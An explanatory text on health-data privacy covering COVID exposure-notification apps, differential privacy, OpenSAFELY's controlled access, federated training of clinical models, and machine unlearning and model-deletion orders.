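The Finnish public health institute's app, Koronavilkku, reached its target of 40% of the population within three months. In *Implementing and Maintaining a SARS-CoV-2 Exposure Notification Application for Mobile Phones*, Pihlajamäki, Wickström and colleagues (2023) report that some health workers were disappointed because the app didn't help with their own contact tracing. It also gave them extra work, since staff had to issue a code to each infected user before that person could send a warning. When cases rose, the codes came later, just as speed mattered most. The institute could collect so little data that it struggled to tell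 whether the app worked. Pihlajamäki and colleagues recommend that future apps at least count the notifications they send. They also suspect that Finns, who trust their government more than most, would have accepted an app that collected more data.

The app for England and Wales sent anonymous daily data, including counts of notifications, to central servers, under a design that Apple, Google and the ICO had approved. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) used these data to study the app's first year, from September 2020. About 2.1 million users reported a positive test, and the app sent about 7 million notifications. Kendall and colleagues estimate that the notifications prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000), or one death prevented for every 730 notifications.

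To estimate the cases prevented, the researchers multiplied the number of notifications by the share of recipients who were infected, the part of the infectious period that remained, the reduction in risky contacts, and the number of later infections each person would have started. The app recorded the notifications, but nobody directly measured how recipients behaved afterward. The researchers assumed that recipients cut their risky contacts by 60% until mid-May 2021 and by 40% after that. Some of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app.

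Two other findings make a substantial benefit more believable. After the operators lowered the risk threshold in October 2020, the app sent 2.9 times as many notifications per infected user, and the estimated number of cases prevented rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Users who had recently received a notification also had higher odds of reporting a positive test than other users, usually more than three times as high and 77 times as high at the peak in May 2021. That peak calls for some caution, because in late April the app had started advising notified users to book a test, so more of their infections were detected.

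The app's benefit depended on how many people took part. It was voluntary, but some venues began requiring visitors to give their details, which helped it reach 18 million active users in July 2021. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* found that limited adoption reduced the Canadian app's effect, and *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* found weaknesses in Belgium's app that other countries had also reported. Australia's COVIDSafe had the central database that the English health service had wanted, yet it found almost no new cases. Australia had few infections for much of that time, but its experience gives little support to the idea that central storage makes an app more useful.

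### Differential privacy

Exposure notification protects people's privacy because nobody collects the data centrally. But health agencies need to hold test results, and they publish statistics based on them. Differential privacy limits what those statistics can reveal about any one person.

An agency adds random noise to a result before publishing it. Its procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

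Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

Including or leaving out one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

One person can change a count of COVID-19 cases by at most 1. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the agency publishing the count should scale the noise it adds to this maximum change. The publishing agency draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is 1 ÷ ε. With ε = 1, the noise is larger than 3 in either direction about 5% of the time.

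Suppose a district has 3 cases and the agency adds Laplace noise with scale 1 and publishes 5. An attacker knows who two of the patients are and wonders whether a neighbour is the third. The probability density at 5 is ½e⁻² ≈ 0.068 if the neighbour is a patient and the true count is 3, and ½e⁻³ ≈ 0.025 if the true count is 2. The published figure is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely if the neighbour is a patient. An attacker who started with a 50% estimate can raise it to 73%, and no other published figure could raise it further.

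The same noise has very different effects on small and large counts.

| ε | Average error | Error for a count of 3 | Error for a count of 3,000 | Highest level to which a 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 333% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.03% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3% | 0.003% | 99.995% |

With differential privacy at ε = 1, the added noise makes no meaningful difference to a district's count of 3,000 cases. A count of 3 will usually be reported as between 0 and 6, which is too imprecise to show whether an outbreak has begun. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* identifies this as a hazard, because noise can create or worsen bias against small groups. Noise distorts small counts the most, and these include the people who most need privacy, such as the only young patient in a borough.

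Privacy losses also add up. If an agency answers ten questions about the same people with ε = 1 each, the total is ε = 10, because an attacker can average the answers and cancel much of the noise. An agency therefore has to set a total privacy budget and stop answering questions when the budget is used up.

Google applied differential privacy to its COVID-19 mobility reports, first published on 2 April 2020. The reports used data from people who had switched on Google's Location History feature to show how visits to shops, parks, stations and workplaces had changed in each country, region and county. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) gives the ε for each count of visitors as 0.11 for countries and regions and 0.22 for counties. Google counted at most four combinations of place and category per person per day at each geographic level, so the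 total ε for one person's visits to public places in a day was at most 4 × (0.11 + 0.11 + 0.22) = 1.76. Google also dropped any figure based on fewer than 100 people after adding noise, and any percentage with at least a 5% chance of being wrong by more than ten points.

The differential privacy guarantee for Google's Community Mobility Reports covers one person's data for one day. Someone who moved around every day for a month could in theory lose up to 30 times as much privacy, about ε = 53, a level that guarantees almost no privacy. In practice, an attacker would find it very hard to pick out one person's routine from totals of 100 people or more. The reports let officials see whether people were staying at home without obtaining records of individual phones.

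Differential privacy protects the data an agency publishes. As NIST points out, it does not necessarily protect the records on the agency's server, so it would not have protected Brazilians' records when their health ministry's passwords were on GitHub.

### Training AI models with differential privacy

Developers can apply the same guarantee to an AI model by treating its finished weights as the published result. Ordinary training uses each small batch of records to adjust the weights so that the model makes fewer errors. The usual private method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate adjustment for each record and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, so an unusual patient's record cannot change the weights much. It then sums the adjustments and adds random noise before changing the weights. The guarantee has a second number, δ, which allows a very small chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε.

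Differentially private training takes longer and makes models less accurate. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which distorts what the model learns.

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of training language models with differential privacy to assign diagnosis codes. It also tested whether an attack could identify the records used to train each model. The attack scored an AUROC of about 0.57 against a model trained without differential privacy and between 0.49 and 0.51 against every private model, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate private method trained two larger models to teach a smaller one, and at ε = 6 it was 8.7% more accurate than training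 a small model directly. It took 38 to 49 hours, compared with 3 hours for the model trained without differential privacy.

The formal privacy guarantee at ε = 6 is weak. In the worst case, an attacker could go from a 50% suspicion that a patient was in the data to 99.8% certainty. The attacks that the researchers tried were far less successful. The noise evidently protects well against current attacks, but the guarantee does not ensure that it will stop better ones.

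Developers also have to decide what counts as one record. A patient may have had a dozen heart tracings, and a guarantee that covers each tracing separately does not hide the fact that the patient is in the data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) extended the protection to whole patients by keeping only each person's latest tracing. This cut one training set from 475,512 tracings to 146,332, and another from about 6.1 million to 1.8 million. Losing about 70% of the data is a serious drawback, and it would be worse for a model like Foresight, which learns from the order of events in a long history. Developers of such a model could treat each patient's whole history as one record, but they would then have to limit the influence of people with very long histories, who are often the sickest.

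### Controlled access: the Five Safes and OpenSAFELY

Adding noise to data is a poor fit for much medical research, because studies often need exact details about small groups. The usual alternative is to control who sees the records and what they may take away. Statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes checklist for this in the early 2000s, and secure data environments in the UK and elsewhere now use it. Several pandemic-era failures each correspond to one of its questions.

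| Safe… | Question | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Foresight, which began without the agreed review |
| people | Can the custodian trust the users to follow the rules? | UK Biobank, where two people used colleagues' logins |
| settings | Does the system prevent unauthorised copying? | UK Biobank before 2024, when it sent data to about 1,500 institutions |
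| data | Has the custodian removed enough identifying detail? | UK Biobank's files on GitHub, which showed diagnosis dates |
| outputs | Do the results reveal anything about individuals? | UK Biobank's platform, where nobody checked exported files |

The safeguards are meant to compensate for one another. GP records contain so many dates that nobody can make them anonymous and still use them to study disease, so a custodian has to rely more on the other four safeguards.

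OpenSAFELY, which researchers used early in the pandemic, goes further than most safe settings. Patient records stay in the data centres of the two companies that supply most English GP practices with their software. Approved researchers write and test their analysis program on artificial records with the same layout as the real ones, then submit it. OpenSAFELY runs the program on the real records, and only the resulting tables and graphs leave the data centres, after staff have checked them.

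OpenSAFELY researchers never see individual patients' records, so they cannot photograph them, copy them to GitHub or offer them on Xianyu. The rules reproduced in Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* also require NHS England to publish the code behind each query, the names of the organisations and lead analysts, the purpose and the approved results.

This openness also affected the politics. OpenSAFELY, too, began with a COVID-only purpose, and in 2025 the Health Secretary extended it to other research and to health policy. The BMA, which objected to reusing the pandemic extract for volunteers' studies, supported this change. Its GP committee praised "a level of transparency with OpenSAFELY not seen elsewhere". GP practices were legally required to comply, but nobody could query a practice's records until the practice had signalled approval to its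 software supplier. OpenSAFELY excludes patients who have told their GP not to share their records, except in some approved public health projects.

NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025* (2025), which provide the legal basis for OpenSAFELY, end on 31 March 2027 unless the Health Secretary sets another date. The 2020 directions for the pandemic extract had no sunset clause of this kind.

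This protection makes research less convenient. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the announcement of the expansion of the OpenSAFELY data*, biostatistician Sheila Bird pointed out that real data are often messier than artificial data. Analysts who write code to check their assumptions need to know in detail how the artificial records were made. Rory Collins of UK Biobank welcomed OpenSAFELY but argued that the biggest discoveries come from comparing many kinds of data at once, such as genes, scans and GP records. Collins has an interest in this argument because he runs UK Biobank, which offers that combination, but the limitation is real.

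OpenSAFELY also leaves the original records in software suppliers' data centres, where a criminal who broke in could access them. A minister can still approve a use of the data that patients dislike.

### Why checks designed for tables fail for AI models

People who check tables remove or round small numbers, such as a count of two patients. They also have to compare each table with earlier ones. Suppose a researcher publishes that 14 patients aged 20 to 50 at one practice have HIV, and later that 13 patients aged 21 to 50 do. Each figure may pass the check on its own, but if the practice has only one 20-year-old patient, the two together reveal that person's diagnosis.

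This checking is slow but possible, because a person can read every number and knows what it means. The same is true of a simple formula such as QCovid, in which each coefficient stands for something like age or diabetes. In a large AI model, no single weight stands for a patient or a disease. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes. Divided among 57 million people, that is about 245 bytes each, in principle enough for more than 100 diagnosis codes per person. Models don't store records this way, but a checker can't rule out leakage by looking at a model's size or reading its weights.

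Checkers have to test the model's behaviour, and Stibbe and colleagues warn that an average result can hide leakage that affects only a few patients. Artificial patient records, which some developers generate with a model and share in place of real ones, raise the same problem. The usual checks measure how closely the artificial records resemble the real ones overall. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) argue that these checks can miss a model that has memorised one patient's data, and that developers should also test for memorisation patient by patient.

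The safest option for now is to keep the model inside the secure environment and check its answers. Researchers could use it to produce a table of predicted heart attacks in a region, and staff could check that table like any other. OpenSAFELY allows only aggregate and anonymous results to leave, which would probably exclude a large model's weights. But a hospital could not use the model for its own patients without connecting to the secure environment.

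### Federated training

Hospitals can use federated learning to train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains its own copy on its own patients' records and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back for another round.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this on 122,251 intensive care stays at Northwestern Medicine and two other American health systems, one in Chicago and one in Boston. Like Foresight, their model, which has 76.9 million weights, learns to predict the next event in a patient's record. They used what it had learned from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. Unlike most federated projects, they could also pool all the records for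 comparison.

With the better averaging methods and ten rounds of training, the federated model scored between 0.010 and 0.024 lower in AUROC than the same model trained on pooled records. A more elaborate method of combining the weights scored 0.13 to 0.17 lower than pooled training. Most of the benefit came within five to ten rounds, so the hospitals did not need to exchange weights often.

However, the federated model was hardly better than the models hospitals could build alone. Each hospital's own model, trained on all its data, scored within about 0.01 of the better federated one. Even pooling all the records raised the best model's average score only from 0.810 to 0.816. Sharing helped hospitals with few patients, but local models generally caught up once they had data from several thousand. This weakens the case for a national collection if the aim is to predict common outcomes in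 intensive care. The results have little bearing on rare diseases, for which no single hospital has enough patients. Rare diseases were the Foresight team's main scientific reason for using everybody's records.

Federated training reduces the number of people who can copy the records and avoids a central database that thieves could steal or ministers could reuse. But the model weights still leave each hospital, and they can reveal information about its patients. Burkhart and colleagues measured accuracy but did not measure this leakage.

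A hospital can add differential privacy before it sends the weights. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) tested this on a model that predicts which patients will die. The model's AUROC fell only from 0.898 to 0.896, so it still ranked patients by risk almost as well. It did noticeably worse on measures that depend on how many of the patients it flags actually die, which matters to a doctor deciding whom to check first. Training also took several times as long. The values of ε ranged from single digits to the low tens, so the formal privacy guarantee was again weak.

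### Removing data from a trained model

Deleting health records does not change a model already trained on them, and its weights keep any influence the records had. This applies whether a patient opts out after training or a law requires officials to delete a pandemic dataset, as Australia's did for COVIDSafe.

The certain way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without her record. For a large model this can take weeks of expensive computing, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) says the altered model should be statistically close to one trained without the record, in the sense used in differential privacy. If the two match exactly, the unlearning is exact. Otherwise it is approximate, and ε and δ measure the gap.

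Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed one exact method in 2021. Developers split the training data into groups, train a separate model on each and combine the models' predictions. To remove a patient's data, they retrain only the model for that patient's group. With 20 groups, this takes about 5% of the computation of a full retraining. But if many people withdraw at once, every model may need retraining. This would almost certainly happen if the 158 volunteers who withdrew from UK Biobank after the Xianyu listings were spread at random over 20 groups. Each model also learns from less data than a single model trained on the full dataset.

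Approximate unlearning methods adjust the model's existing weights, for example by training it to do worse on the record being removed. They take less computation than retraining without the record, but their results are hard to verify. Measuring how far the adjusted model differs from a retrained one would require retraining many times, so researchers instead use indirect tests, such as checking whether an attacker can still detect the record.

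Unlearning can also harm privacy. If developers overdo it, the model performs unusually badly on the patient's record, and an attacker can infer that the record was once in the training data. Removing the most exposed patients can make others easier to detect, because their records then stand out more. Somebody could also send false deletion requests to damage the model or run up the developer's costs. Marino and colleagues still think the technique is worth developing, but note that other researchers doubt whether it can deliver a right to be forgotten.

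Differential privacy makes much of the work of removing patients' data from a trained model unnecessary. If developers trained the model with a small privacy-loss parameter (ε) for each patient, it is already close to the model they would have built without any one patient's data. The protection weakens as more patients withdraw together, because ε grows with the size of the group.

A regulator that finds a model unlawful can order the developer to destroy it. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. A 2022 settlement with the commission required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that national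 regulators could order the deletion of a model whose developers had processed personal data unlawfully.

Orders to delete a model avoid the need to remove one person's influence from it, and they take away the developer's reward for breaking the rules. They also eliminate any good the model could do, so a regulator may hesitate to use one against a medical model that predicts disease well. The orders work only if the developer knows where every copy is. NHS England could delete Foresight from the one folder that holds it. If it had released the weights to hospitals and companies, it would, like UK Biobank, have no technical way to erase the copies held by other institutions.
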